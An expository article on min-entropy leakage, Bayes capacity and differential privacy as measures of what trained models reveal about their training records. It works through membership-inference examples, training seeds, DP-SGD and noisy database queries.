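# Min-entropy leakage and differential privacy as measures of what a model reveals about its training records

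## How leakage is measured by the chance of guessing a secret

Min-entropy leakage and differential privacy are two measures of how much the output of a computation reveals about its input. Min-entropy leakage compares an attacker's chance of guessing a secret before and after seeing an output. It was developed in quantitative information flow, a branch of computer security that studies programs, protocols and side channels. Differential privacy, which comes from the study of statistical databases, limits how far one person's data can shift the probabilities of the outputs. Both apply to machine learning, where the input is a collection of training records, such as medical files or private messages, and the computation is training. Training adjusts a large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model fits the records.

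When an organisation shares a trained model's outputs or weights, someone who sees them may become better at guessing whether a particular patient's file was among the training records, or what the file contained. Min-entropy leakage and differential privacy both describe how much better, but in different terms.

### Secret, prior and channel

A *secret* is whatever the attacker wants to guess. It may be the whole training set, one record, one field of a record, or just whether the organisation used a particular record. The choice matters because the same model can leak a lot about one of these and almost nothing about another. The *prior* π gives the probability π_x that the attacker assigns to each possible value x of the secret before seeing any output.

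The *channel* C is a table with a row for each secret and a column for each output. Its entry C_xy is the probability of output y when the secret is x, so every row sums to 1. For a learned model, these probabilities must also include the randomness of training, which comes from the starting weights, the order of the records and any noise the developer adds on purpose. Training runs on identical records therefore produce different models, and a single row covers them all. If the secret is one record, the row also averages over whatever the attacker does not know about the others. *An axiomatization of information flow measures* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2019) points out that the theory normally assumes the attacker knows the whole table, so ignorance of how a system works never counts as protection.

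For example, someone who has a patient's record runs a membership test on a hospital's model to find out whether the record was in its training set. The test returns "member" for 60% of the records in the training set and 10% of those outside it.

| Secret | Output "member" | Output "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| Member | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Non-member | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Before running the test, the attacker can do no better than name the secret with the highest prior probability. The chance that this guess is right is the *prior vulnerability*:

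V(π) = max_x π_x

After seeing output y, the attacker names the x for which π_x C_xy is largest. Adding up over the outputs gives the *posterior vulnerability*, the average chance of a right guess with the output in hand:

V(π, C) = Σ_y max_x π_x C_xy

*Min-entropy leakage* is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio:

leakage = log₂ [ V(π, C) / V(π) ]

Suppose that membership and non-membership are equally likely, so that V(π) = 0.50. When the test returns "member", the two products are 0.30 and 0.05; the attacker guesses "member", and the output contributes 0.30. When it returns "non-member", the products are 0.20 and 0.45, and the contribution is 0.45. The posterior vulnerability is therefore 0.75. The best guess has become 1.5 times as likely to be right, a leakage of log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits. A full bit would mean a doubling. (These are averages: a "member" answer taken alone makes the guess right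 86% of the time, so a single output can leak more than the average.)

The name comes from the *min-entropy* of the secret, −log₂ V(π), which measures uncertainty against one guess. Leakage is this quantity minus −log₂ V(π, C), the uncertainty that remains. Papers print the minus signs inconsistently, so it is safer to think of leakage as the logarithm of the ratio V(π, C)/V(π). The order of operations also matters. Alvim and colleagues give a case with prior (1/3, 2/3) where computing the min-entropy left after each output and then averaging raises the uncertainty from 0.58 to 0.67 bits, which would make the leakage negative. Averaging the vulnerabilities before taking the logarithm correctly gives zero leakage in that case.

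Much early work on leakage used Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of what one variable reveals about another, but it does not track the chance of guessing a secret in one try. Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2009), in *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks*, compare two noisy channels with three secrets and three outputs each. In the first, every secret produces its own output with probability 2/3 and each of the other two with probability 1/6. In the second, the probability of a secret's own output is still 2/3, but the remaining 1/3 all goes to one neighbouring output. Under a uniform prior, both channels raise an attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try from 1/3 to 2/3. Yet the Shannon capacity, the largest mutual information over all priors, is 1/3 of a bit for the first channel and 2/3 of a bit for the second.

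### The prior that makes leakage largest

The figure of 0.585 bits rests on an even prior, and a designer seldom knows what attackers believe beforehand. Braun and colleagues prove that the even prior is in fact the worst case for the ratio. The argument takes a few lines. No π_x exceeds V(π), so for every output y

max_x π_x C_xy ≤ V(π) · max_x C_xy.

Summing over the outputs and dividing by V(π) gives

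V(π, C) / V(π) ≤ Σ_y max_x C_xy.

The right-hand side no longer contains the prior. If each of the n secrets has probability 1/n, then π_x equals V(π) for every x and the inequality becomes an equality. The largest possible leakage is therefore log₂ of the sum of the column maxima. That sum is the *Bayes capacity* of the channel. For the membership test it is 0.60 + 0.90 = 1.5, so no prior yields more than log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.585 bits of leakage.

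An even prior maximises the improvement in the attacker's chance of guessing correctly, not the chance itself. If the attacker is already 99% sure that the record is in the training set, neither output changes the best guess, so the leakage is zero even though the guess is nearly always right. Even odds of membership are also seldom realistic. An even prior does not always give the attacker the lowest chance of success. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) remark in *Beyond Epsilon* that any uneven prior only makes the secret easier to recover, which holds for channels that treat all secrets alike but not in general. With prior probabilities of 0.6 for membership and 0.4 against, the attacker who runs the test is right 72% of the time, compared with 75% under even odds.

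Gonze and colleagues also relate the Bayes capacity to the chance of recovering a secret. With k equally likely secrets, that chance is the capacity divided by k, here 1.5/2 = 0.75. They show that this is the same success rate that earlier privacy research used for one-try attacks on randomised reports from individual users.

### Attackers who want something other than an exact guess

Few attackers need the secret exactly. One may be content with a salary to the nearest thousand, or with a face that a relative would recognise. A *gain function* g(w, x) describes such aims: it gives the attacker's reward for making guess w when the true secret is x. The guesses w need not be possible secrets; they can be partial descriptions, or lists of several candidates. The two vulnerabilities become

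V_g(π) = max_w Σ_x π_x g(w, x)

V_g(π, C) = Σ_y max_w Σ_x π_x C_xy g(w, x)

and a reward of 1 for the exact secret and 0 for anything else gives back the definitions above.

There are endlessly many gain functions, so it would be reasonable to fear that a channel which looks safe under one leaks badly under another. For the ratio this cannot happen. A result that specialists call the Miracle Theorem states that, for every prior and every non-negative gain function,

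V_g(π, C) / V_g(π) ≤ Σ_y max_x C_xy,

provided that V_g(π) is above zero. The Bayes capacity, computed with the crudest of attackers in mind, bounds them all. The proof resembles the earlier one. For any output y and guess w, replacing every C_xy by the largest entry in the column can only increase Σ_x π_x C_xy g(w, x), and what remains of the sum is at most V_g(π). Adding up over y gives the bound.

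The replacement works only if no term is negative. For example, an attacker might gain 1 for a right answer about membership and lose 0.9 for a wrong one. With even odds of membership, the expected gain is 0.05 without the test and 0.525 with it. The ratio is 10.5, which exceeds the capacity of 1.5. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) restricts the theory to non-negative gains because of such problems with ratios.

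The theorem also applies only to ordinary expected gain. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) covers attackers who average their gains in other ways, and for them the leakage can exceed the Bayes capacity. For example, if an attacker averages the square roots of the gains and squares the result, the two vulnerabilities in the membership example become 0.25 and 0.5625, and the ratio is 2.25.

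Under its conditions, the bound can be reached even where min-entropy leakage is zero. Alvim and colleagues illustrate this with a cancer test that is positive for 90% of patients with cancer and 7% of those without. If one person in 125 has cancer, "no cancer" is the best guess whatever the result, so the min-entropy leakage is zero. If the attacker instead values a correct guess of cancer 124 times as highly as a correct guess of its absence, this cancels the skew in the prior, and the test multiplies the attacker's expected gain by 1.83, which is exactly the test's Bayes capacity. Weighting each secret by the reciprocal of its probability achieves the Bayes capacity for any channel and any prior that gives every secret a nonzero probability. Zero min-entropy leakage under a skewed prior therefore shows only that an attacker who values all correct guesses equally gains nothing.

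The bound also holds when the attacker wants to guess something that is not in the records, such as a disease risk of the patient's brother, and knows how it relates to what is in them. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) let the attacker guess any discrete quantity that depends on the output only through the secret. They take the largest ratio, over all such quantities, of the chance of guessing correctly after seeing the output to the chance before, and again get the sum of the column maxima. The designer controls this largest ratio but not the attacker's initial chance. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, a channel with capacity 1.5 raises it to at most 1.5 in 10,000.

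Because leakage compares vulnerabilities by their ratio, the same value can describe very different risks, as another example from Alvim and colleagues shows. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user, picked at random. For an attacker who wants the entire list, the chance of success rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990. For an attacker who wants any one password, it rises from 2^−10, roughly one in a thousand, to certainty. Both leakages are 10 bits. A training set is a list of this kind, so a leakage in bits means little without the prior vulnerability it multiplies. The difference V(π, C) − V(π) distinguishes these two cases but is harder to work with. Its largest value need not occur at the even prior, and deciding whether that value exceeds a given threshold is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. Issa and colleagues give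 a simple upper bound, one minus the reciprocal of the Bayes capacity. For the membership test this bound is one third, and the actual difference under even odds is 0.25.

Several research communities arrived at this quantity independently and gave it different names. *Bayes capacity* usually means the sum of the column maxima, and *min-capacity* its base-2 logarithm. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) notes that min-capacity equals the *maximal leakage* of Issa and colleagues. Issa and colleagues use natural logarithms, so they would give 0.405 for the example where base 2 gives 0.585. They prove that maximal leakage is the *Sibson mutual information of order infinity*, which belongs to a family of measures that includes ordinary mutual information at order one. Esposito, Gastpar and Issa (2026) survey the family in *Sibson α-Mutual Information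 and its Variational Representations*. Apart from the logarithm, all four names refer to the same number, as long as the prior gives every secret some probability.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy involves no prior and no guess. It compares *neighbouring datasets*, two datasets that differ in one record. A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of outputs,

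Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Gaboardi gives this form in the lecture slides *Differential Privacy*. With δ = 0, it reduces to *ε-differential privacy*, also called pure differential privacy, under which removing or changing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. Small values of ε mean strong protection, and at ε = 0 the output would not depend on the data.

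In the membership example, let D be the hospital's data with the patient's record and D′ the same data without it. A "member" output is 0.60/0.10 = 6 times as likely under D as under D′, and a "non-member" output is 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 times as likely under D′ as under D. The smallest ε that fits the table is the natural logarithm of the larger ratio, ln 6 ≈ 1.79. Under pure differential privacy, the training algorithm's ε cannot be smaller than this and may well be larger, because the table covers only one pair of datasets and one way of probing the model.

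The ε of 1.79 and the min-entropy leakage of 0.585 cannot be compared directly, because ε is a natural logarithm and min-entropy leakage is in bits. In base 2, the factor of 6 is 2.58 bits. Even in the same units, the two values would measure different things. The factor e^ε is the largest ratio between two entries in a column, and it limits how far any one output can shift the odds. Here, a "member" answer turns even odds into six to one. The Bayes capacity is the sum of the largest entry in each column, so an output that rarely occurs adds little to it.

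The allowance δ is there largely to accommodate Gaussian noise. *A Tail of Two Densities* (2019) explains that such noise satisfies no pure guarantee. Moving a bell curve sideways changes its height by a factor that grows without limit far out in the tail, so no finite ε covers every output. A small δ covers the rare outputs that exceed the ε bound. But if δ is large, the guarantee can be weak even when ε is small. The membership test satisfies the definition with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10 and δ = 0.3, but a δ of that size would also permit an algorithm to publish each record outright with probability 0.3. Developers therefore usually keep δ well below one divided by the number of records.

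Two more properties matter for training. The first is *group privacy*. Under pure differential privacy, if two datasets differ in k records, the probabilities of any given output differ by at most a factor of e^(kε), because one dataset can be turned into the other by changing one record at a time. A guarantee that is strong for one patient can therefore be weak for a large family. The second is *composition*. Several differentially private computations on the same data are also differentially private when taken together, but the total privacy loss is larger. In the simplest version, the values of ε add up.

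### Training with noise, and three attacks

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. Each step of ordinary training takes a random batch of records, computes each record's gradient (the direction in which a change in the weights would most increase the model's error on that record), and moves the weights the opposite way. DP-SGD first shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length R to exactly R, adds up the gradients, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σR to every coordinate of the sum. This clipping limits what one record can contribute, and the noise is proportional to that limit, so adding or removing any one record changes the distribution of a step's result only slightly. The ε and δ for the entire run come from composing the guarantees for all the steps, taking into account that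 each record enters only a random share of the batches. More noise gives a smaller ε and usually a less accurate model.

Attacks on training data differ in which secret they try to guess. *Membership inference* is guessing whether a given record was in the training set. The secret has two possible values, so the Bayes capacity cannot exceed 2, or one bit. *Attribute inference* is guessing an unknown field of a training record whose other fields the attacker knows, such as a diagnosis given a patient's age, postcode and sex. The secret ranges over the possible values of the field, and the prior is rarely uniform, because the known fields are correlated with the unknown one. *Reconstruction* is guessing a whole training record. The number of possible secrets can be very large and the prior vulnerability tiny, and a gain function that rewards near misses often describes the attacker better than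 one that requires an exact match.

### Further computation cannot add leakage

*Post-processing* is any further computation on an output that does not use the secret again. It can increase neither measure. Let R_yz be the probability that the further computation turns output y into final output z. The attacker who sees only z has posterior vulnerability

Σ_z max_x Σ_y π_x C_xy R_yz ≤ Σ_z Σ_y R_yz max_x π_x C_xy = V(π, C).

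The inequality holds because choosing the best x separately for each y is at least as good as choosing one x for all of them. The final equality holds because each row of R sums to 1. The prior vulnerability has not changed, so the leakage cannot rise. In the 2019 paper, Alvim and colleagues prove the same result for any vulnerability that averages over outputs and never falls when the attacker sees an output, including those defined by the gain functions above.

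If M is differentially private, applying a function f to its output preserves the guarantee. When f is fixed, f(M(D)) lands in S exactly when M(D) lands in the set of outputs that f maps into S, and the definition already covers that set. A randomised f is a random choice among fixed functions, and averaging over that choice preserves the inequality.

Maximum leakage can fall while ε stays the same. Suppose the operator of the membership test randomly changes nine out of ten "member" answers to "non-member". Members now get a "member" answer 6% of the time and non-members 1% of the time. The column maxima are 0.06 and 0.99, so the capacity drops from 1.5 to 1.05 and the maximum leakage from 0.585 to 0.07 bits. A "member" answer is now rarer, but it is still 6 times as likely for a member as for a non-member (0.06/0.01), so ε stays at 1.79.

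A trained model's replies are post-processing of its weights, because the program computes them from the weights, the user's question and perhaps some fresh randomness, without going back to the training records. Someone who can only question the model therefore learns no more about those records than someone who holds the weights, no matter how many questions they ask or how they choose them. A guarantee that DP-SGD gives for the weights also covers every reply, provided the program does not use the records again. If a developer attaches a search tool that looks up the original records while the model composes its answer, the guarantee does not cover what the tool brings back.

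## A deterministic program and a classifier that returns only labels

In *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (2009), Geoffrey Smith argued that a leakage of x bits should help someone calculate a bound on the threat. Shannon entropy, which averages uncertainty over all the values a secret can take, gives little help if the threat is a correct guess in one try. Smith was objecting to a consensus, forming in the 2000s, that leakage should be measured as the drop in the secret's Shannon entropy when the attacker sees the output, which is the mutual information.

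An attacker's probability of guessing a secret with entropy H can exceed 2^−H. Gaboardi and Stoughton's lecture slides *Quantitative Information Flow* give an example with ten possible values, the most likely of which has probability 0.5. The entropy is about 2.44 bits and 2^−2.44 is about 0.18, but the attacker is right half the time. Fano's inequality gives a valid bound, but often a very weak one. For a program that outputs the last 5 bits of a random 32-bit number, it guarantees only that the attacker guesses the number wrongly at least 81% of the time. The attacker is actually right once in 2^27 tries, or about 134 million.

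### Smith's two programs

Smith makes the case with two programs. The secret is an 8k-bit whole number, with k at least 2, and all 2^(8k) values are equally likely. The *one-in-eight program* outputs the secret if it is divisible by 8 and otherwise outputs 1. The *last-bits program* always outputs the last k+1 bits of the secret.

Both programs are deterministic: the secret fixes the output. The mutual information is then simply the entropy of the output. In the one-in-eight program, the output 1 has probability 7/8, and each of the 2^(8k−3) multiples of 8 has probability 2^(−8k). The Shannon leakage is therefore

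(7/8) · log₂(8/7) + 2^(8k−3) · 2^(−8k) · 8k ≈ 0.169 + k.

The last-bits program leaks k+1 bits, so by Shannon's measure it is slightly the worse of the two.

The chances of guessing the secret are very different. One time in eight, the one-in-eight program hands over the secret itself. The last-bits program always leaves 7k−1 bits unknown, so a guess is right with probability 2^−(7k−1). For a 64-bit secret (k = 8), the figures are:

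| Program | Shannon leakage | Chance of a right guess | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-eight | 8.17 bits | about 1/8 | 61 bits |
| Last-bits | 9 bits | 2^−55 | 9 bits |

The average number of guesses an attacker needs is no better a measure. It is about 7 × 10^18 for the one-in-eight program and 2 × 10^16 for the last-bits program, so the last-bits program again looks worse. The average doesn't reflect that the attacker's first guess against the one-in-eight program is certain to be right in one case in eight.

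### Counting the possible outputs

For programs like these, min-entropy leakage is easy to calculate. Suppose that all secrets are equally likely, so that the leakage is log₂ of the sum of the column maxima, and that a deterministic program has m possible outputs. Each row of the channel contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Every possible output comes from at least one secret, so every column contains a 1 and the maxima add up to m:

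leakage = log₂ m.

If all secret inputs are equally likely, a deterministic program's min-entropy leakage is log₂ m bits, where m is the number of possible outputs. The one-in-eight program has 2^(8k−3) + 1 possible outputs, so it leaks almost exactly 8k−3 bits. The last-bits program has 2^(k+1), so it leaks k+1 bits. Under an uneven prior, log₂ m is an upper limit on the leakage.

Smith noticed that log₂ m is also the Shannon capacity of a deterministic program, and wondered whether this was a coincidence. The two measures agree here only on the maximum leakage, and they reach it under different priors. Shannon leakage is largest when all outputs are equally likely, whereas min-entropy leakage is largest when all secrets are equally likely. For randomised channels, even the maximums can differ, as the pair from Braun and colleagues in the previous section shows.

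Measuring the leakage of one query at a time can also be misleading. The questions "is the password g?" and "is the password at most g?" each have two possible answers, so by the rule each leaks 1 bit. Suppose there are 2^20 possible passwords, about a million. Twenty questions of the first kind separate them into at most 21 groups, and the attacker's final guess is right about one time in 50,000. Twenty well-chosen questions of the second kind separate all 2^20 passwords, so the attacker can identify the right one.

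### Objections to the one-guess attacker

Smith justifies considering an attacker who gets only one guess by noting that m guesses succeed with probability at most m times that of the best single guess. If a hundred guesses give an attacker a 50% chance of success, the best single guess gives at least a 0.5% chance.

Measuring leakage by a single guess can still hide important differences between programs. Smith considers a third program, which outputs all but the last three bits of the secret. It has almost the same number of outputs as the one-in-eight program, and so almost the same leakage. But an attacker with eight guesses always recovers the secret from the third program, and only about one time in eight from the one-in-eight program. If a wrong guess sets off an alarm, the one-in-eight program may be more dangerous, because the attacker can see when a guess is safe. Smith concedes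 that no single number captures all such threats, but argues that an attacker with one guess is a basic concern.

Gain functions, which Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012) introduced in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, can describe both situations. For the alarm, Gaboardi and Stoughton list a function that gives 1 for a right guess, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no guess. The attacker gains 1/8 on average from the one-in-eight program. The attacker gains nothing from the third program, because guessing would yield 1/8 − 7/8 = −3/4 on average and it is better not to guess. Shannon entropy also fits this framework. According to *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), it corresponds to an attacker who tries to state the correct probabilities of all the secrets instead of naming one. It is a sound measure for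 that attacker, but most people who want a password have a different goal.

Another objection is to the uniform prior. Malacaria (2011), in *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability Measures of Information Flow*, argues that an analysis of code should not depend on anything outside the code, such as the distribution of the secret. Malacaria proves that one deterministic program leaks at least as much as another under every prior exactly when it distinguishes every pair of secrets that the other does. This condition is the same whether leakage is defined by Shannon's measure or for an attacker with one guess or any other number of guesses.

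Smith's two programs are not related in this way. If the attacker already knows that the secret is odd, the one-in-eight program always outputs 1 and reveals nothing, while the last-bits program reveals k further bits. Smith's ranking therefore depends on the prior, as Malacaria says. But Malacaria's comparison does not rank such pairs, so anyone choosing between them still needs a prior. The theorem also covers only deterministic programs.

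Finally, the theory assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. Suppose the secret is a 1,000-bit prime p. A program that outputs p² and one that outputs p times a random larger prime both leak p completely in theory, although recovering p from the second output requires factoring a very large number. Gaboardi and Stoughton's slides include a textbook passage arguing that this protection may not last, since a quantum computer could factor the number efficiently. *Quantitative Information Flow Under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries* describes the dispute between Shannon entropy and min-entropy as long-standing, but by 2025 a course at Aarhus University, *Quantitative security*, presented min-entropy as the consensus definition.

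### A classifier with a known seed

A *classifier* is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Suppose a hospital trains one to sort scans into ten diagnoses, and users see only the chosen label. The training program makes its random choices with a generator that starts from a number called the *seed*. If the hospital publishes the seed, and its hardware does the arithmetic in the same order every time, the same records always produce the same model. The labels are then a deterministic function of the training set, so the counting rule applies.

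One query has ten possible answers and can leak at most log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits about the training set. A thousand queries have 10^1000 possible sequences of answers, so the limit is 3,322 bits. The limit holds even if the attacker chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

The limit is useless for a single patient because it allows the chance of a right guess to grow by a factor of 10^1000, which rules nothing out unless the initial chance is below 10^−1000. For membership, the rule is useless even for one query, because it allows 3.32 bits of leakage and membership can leak at most one bit.

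Suppose an attacker knows the seed and every record except the patient's, and wants to know whether the hospital used a particular version of that record. The attacker can train one model with the record and one without it, then compare their answers to the thousand queries. If any answers differ, the hospital's answers show whether it used the record, and the leakage is 1 bit if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand. If all the answers match, the leakage is zero. The number of possible labels is the same in both cases.

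A deterministic model has no finite ε under differential privacy unless it ignores its data. If two neighbouring datasets lead to different outputs, the output for the first has probability 1 under the first dataset and 0 under the second. The definition would then require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which no finite ε satisfies. An allowance δ helps only if it is 1, and every model satisfies the definition at that value. Such a pair of datasets exists for any model that uses its data, because any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time. If none of those changes ever altered the output, the output would be the same for every dataset.

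Hiding the model's confidence scores and returning only labels does not prevent membership inference either. *AdaMixup* (2025) describes an attack that Choquette-Choo and colleagues published in 2021. The attacker makes many slightly altered copies of a record, submits them all, and counts how often the model still returns the record's true label. Models tend to be more consistent on records from their training set, so a high count suggests membership. *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (2026) lists later versions that need only the text a language model generates.

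### A hidden seed

Now suppose the hospital picks the seed at random and keeps it secret. For a given scan, the model returns label A with probability 0.7 if it was trained with the patient's record and 0.6 if it was trained without it.

| Training data | Label A | Another label |
|---|---|---|
| With the record | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Without the record | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Counting the two outputs gives an upper bound of 1 bit of leakage. The column maxima are 0.7 and 0.4, so the channel leaks at most log₂ 1.1 ≈ 0.14 bits. If a record is equally likely to be a member or not, the attacker's chance of guessing membership correctly rises from 50% to 55%. The counting bound is about seven times too high because it assumes every column contains a 1.

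This protection may depend on keeping the seed secret. An attacker who knows the seed can work out both labels. The hospital's answer then reveals membership with certainty if the labels differ, and nothing if they agree. Given the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, the labels could differ for anywhere from 10% to 70% of seeds, so this attacker guesses correctly between 55% and 85% of the time. At the low end of that range, publishing the seed adds no leakage, while at the high end it raises the leakage from 0.14 to 0.77 bits.

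Hyland and Tople (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Intrinsic Privacy of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tried to measure the protection that ordinary training gives when the seed is hidden. They assumed an attacker who sees the final weights and knows everything about the training procedure except the seed. On four datasets, they found that changing the seed moved the weights much more than leaving out any one record. They then treated the effect of the seed as Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and calculated

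ε = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ/σ,

where Δ is the largest change in the weights that one record can cause. For logistic regression, a simple kind of classifier, ε came out between 3.95 and 23.10 with a theoretical limit for Δ, and between 1.25 and 4.22 with the largest Δ they measured. For neural networks it was above 40, which would allow one record to change a probability by a factor of more than 10^17.

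Even the lower figures are not guarantees. Hyland and Tople acknowledge that the formula is valid only for ε below 1, and none of their estimates is that small. The estimates also describe particular datasets, whereas differential privacy has to hold for all pairs of neighbouring datasets. In *Gaussian Membership Inference Privacy*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and Kasneci (2023) use a weaker standard that considers only realistic membership attacks, and conclude that ordinary training offers "an elementary level" of protection.

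The seed also affects how well real attacks work. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tested attacks on a small language model trained on clinical notes three times, changing only the seed. Each attack's score is how often it ranks a random member above a random non-member. The best attack scored 0.88 with one seed and 0.83 with each of the other two. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that a leading attack identified different records as vulnerable from one training run to the next, even when it produced no false positives in any run. A test of one trained model therefore uses a single draw from each row of the channel, and a record that looks safe in one model may be exposed in the next.

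### Three sources of randomness

Whether randomness protects a record depends on what the attacker knows about the randomness and whether they can request more of it. In a trained model, randomness can come from three places.

The developer controls the initial weights and batch order, but they may not stay secret. Developers often publish seeds to make their results reproducible, and many use a default seed, which was 42 in *What Hard Tokens Reveal*. A trained model can also carry traces of its seed. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) finds that a language model's random initial weights leave preferences for certain tokens (words or parts of words) that remain detectable throughout training. This might let an attacker check a guess at the seed. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers could tell which of several models had generated a text, even when the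 models differed only in their initial weights or the order of their data. Such models became more alike with long training, however.

A DP-SGD guarantee does not rely on random initial weights, so it holds even if the attacker knows them. However, the usual calculation of ε relies on the random choice of records for each batch, so the attacker must not know which records were in which batch. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) therefore requires a cryptographically secure generator for the batches and the added noise, but not for other random steps.

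**Noise added for privacy.** The attacker may know how much noise the developer adds, but not its actual values. The other steps of DP-SGD are deterministic once the batches are fixed, so someone who also knew the noise could treat the whole run as a deterministic program. In practice the noise comes from a generator with a short seed, perhaps 128 bits, and an attacker with unlimited computing power could try every seed. *A General Approach* points out that almost all implementations are therefore private only against attackers with limited computing power.

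The developer also must not train with several seeds and publish only the best run, because the ε calculated for one run does not cover that choice. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) compares 500 training runs per setting and finds that accuracy often varies much more with DP-SGD than with ordinary training, which makes this selection tempting.

**Sampling at inference.** Some models make a random choice each time they answer, as language models usually do when they generate text. The attacker often has the most control in this case, because many services let users adjust the randomness or turn it off, and anyone can repeat a question. If the probabilities 0.7 and 0.6 came from this kind of sampling, a hundred repetitions would give a hundred independent answers. An attacker who counted the A's could then guess membership correctly about 85%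 of the time, compared with 55% after one answer. If the probabilities came from a hidden training seed instead, the model would give the same label all hundred times, and the attacker would learn nothing after the first. The hospital would lose this protection if it retrained on the same records with new seeds and released each model, because each one would give the attacker another independent answer.

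## A noisy query to a small database, with and without differential privacy

A database owner who adds noise on purpose knows the probability of every answer and can calculate both measures exactly. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *Differential Privacy: on the trade-off between Utility and Information Leakage*, use a database small enough to do this by hand. It records the eye colours of two people, Alice and Bob. Each has blue eyes, has black eyes or is absent, which makes nine possible databases. Every database has four neighbours, which differ from it in one person's value, and the other four differ in both.

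### Two noisy counts with the same leakage

Suppose that the owner lets people ask how many of the two have blue eyes. An exact answer would be 0, 1 or 2. It would leak up to log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits about the database, and it would have no finite ε, like any deterministic program that uses its data. The owner can blur the answer instead. One way is *uniform noise*, which adds −1, 0 or 1 to the true count, each with probability 1/3:

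| True count | Answer −1 | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Another is *geometric noise*, which halves the probability with each further step away from the true count and moves any answer outside the range to the nearest end. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues apply this method to a count of votes. For Alice and Bob it gives:

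| True count | Answer 0 | Answer 1 | Answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In both tables the column maxima add up to 5/3, so both methods leak at most log₂ (5/3) = 0.74 bits about the database. An attacker who starts with nine equally likely databases guesses the right one 18.5% of the time after seeing the answer, compared with 11.1% before. The two methods are also equally useful, because an honest user can recover the true count five times in nine with either if the three counts are equally likely.

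Only geometric noise is differentially private. In its table, changing the count by one never changes a probability by more than a factor of 2, so ε = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Uniform noise has no finite ε, because the answer 3 occurs only when Alice and Bob both have blue eyes, so anyone who sees it knows both values. Two kinds of noise can therefore have the same leakage but different ε, although a finite ε always limits the leakage.

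### How much a differentially private answer can leak

Alvim, Andrés and colleagues prove the limit for a database of u people, each with one of v possible values, where "absent" counts as a value if people may be missing. If the answer satisfies ε-differential privacy, then for every prior

leakage ≤ u · log₂ [ v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ].

A short proof adds up the channel table column by column. Take any output y and let M_y be the largest entry in its column. Differential privacy allows a factor of at most e^ε for each person whose value changes. If a database differs in d people from the one where the maximum occurs, its entry is therefore at least M_y · e^(−dε). The number of such databases is C(u, d) · (v − 1)^d, since there are C(u, d) ways to choose the d people and each of them can take v − 1 other values. By the binomial theorem, the whole column adds up to at least

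M_y · Σ_d C(u, d) (v − 1)^d e^(−dε) = M_y · (1 + (v − 1) e^(−ε))^u.

The table has v^u rows, and each of them sums to 1, so all the columns together add up to v^u. Hence

Σ_y M_y ≤ v^u / (1 + (v − 1) e^(−ε))^u = [ v e^ε / (v − 1 + e^ε) ]^u.

The left-hand side is the Bayes capacity, and taking the logarithm gives the bound. Alvim, Andrés and colleagues use the same count of databases at each distance, but first rearrange the table so that each column's largest entry lies on the diagonal and all the diagonal entries are equal. This doesn't change the leakage or weaken the privacy.

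No smaller bound in terms of u, v and ε is possible, because some channels reach this one. In the channel that the authors construct, the output is itself a database, and its probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each person whose value is wrong. Every inequality in the proof then becomes an equality. For Alice and Bob with ε = ln 2, the probabilities are:

| People with a wrong value | Number of databases | Probability of each | Total |
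|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 |

The attacker's chance of guessing the database correctly rises from 1/9 to 1/4, a leakage of log₂(9/4) = 1.17 bits. The noisy count with the same ε leaks 0.74 bits. The paper's worked example gives the largest entry of this table as 3e^ε/(2 + e^ε), which exceeds 1 for every positive ε, but its appendix has the correct value, [e^ε/(2 + e^ε)]². The owner would get the same probabilities by randomising Alice's and Bob's values separately, a method called randomised response.

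Barthe and Köpf (2011), in *Information-Theoretic Bounds for Differentially Private Mechanisms*, had independently studied the case v = 2. They wanted to hide whether each person is in the database, so the two values are "present" and "absent". According to Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, Barthe and Köpf proved an upper bound that was not tight in general. They also showed that the best possible bound must be at least as large as an expression that turned out to be the formula above with v = 2. Because this expression grows with the number of people, no bound can depend on ε alone. Barthe and Köpf told the other group that they too had conjectured it to be the exact limit.

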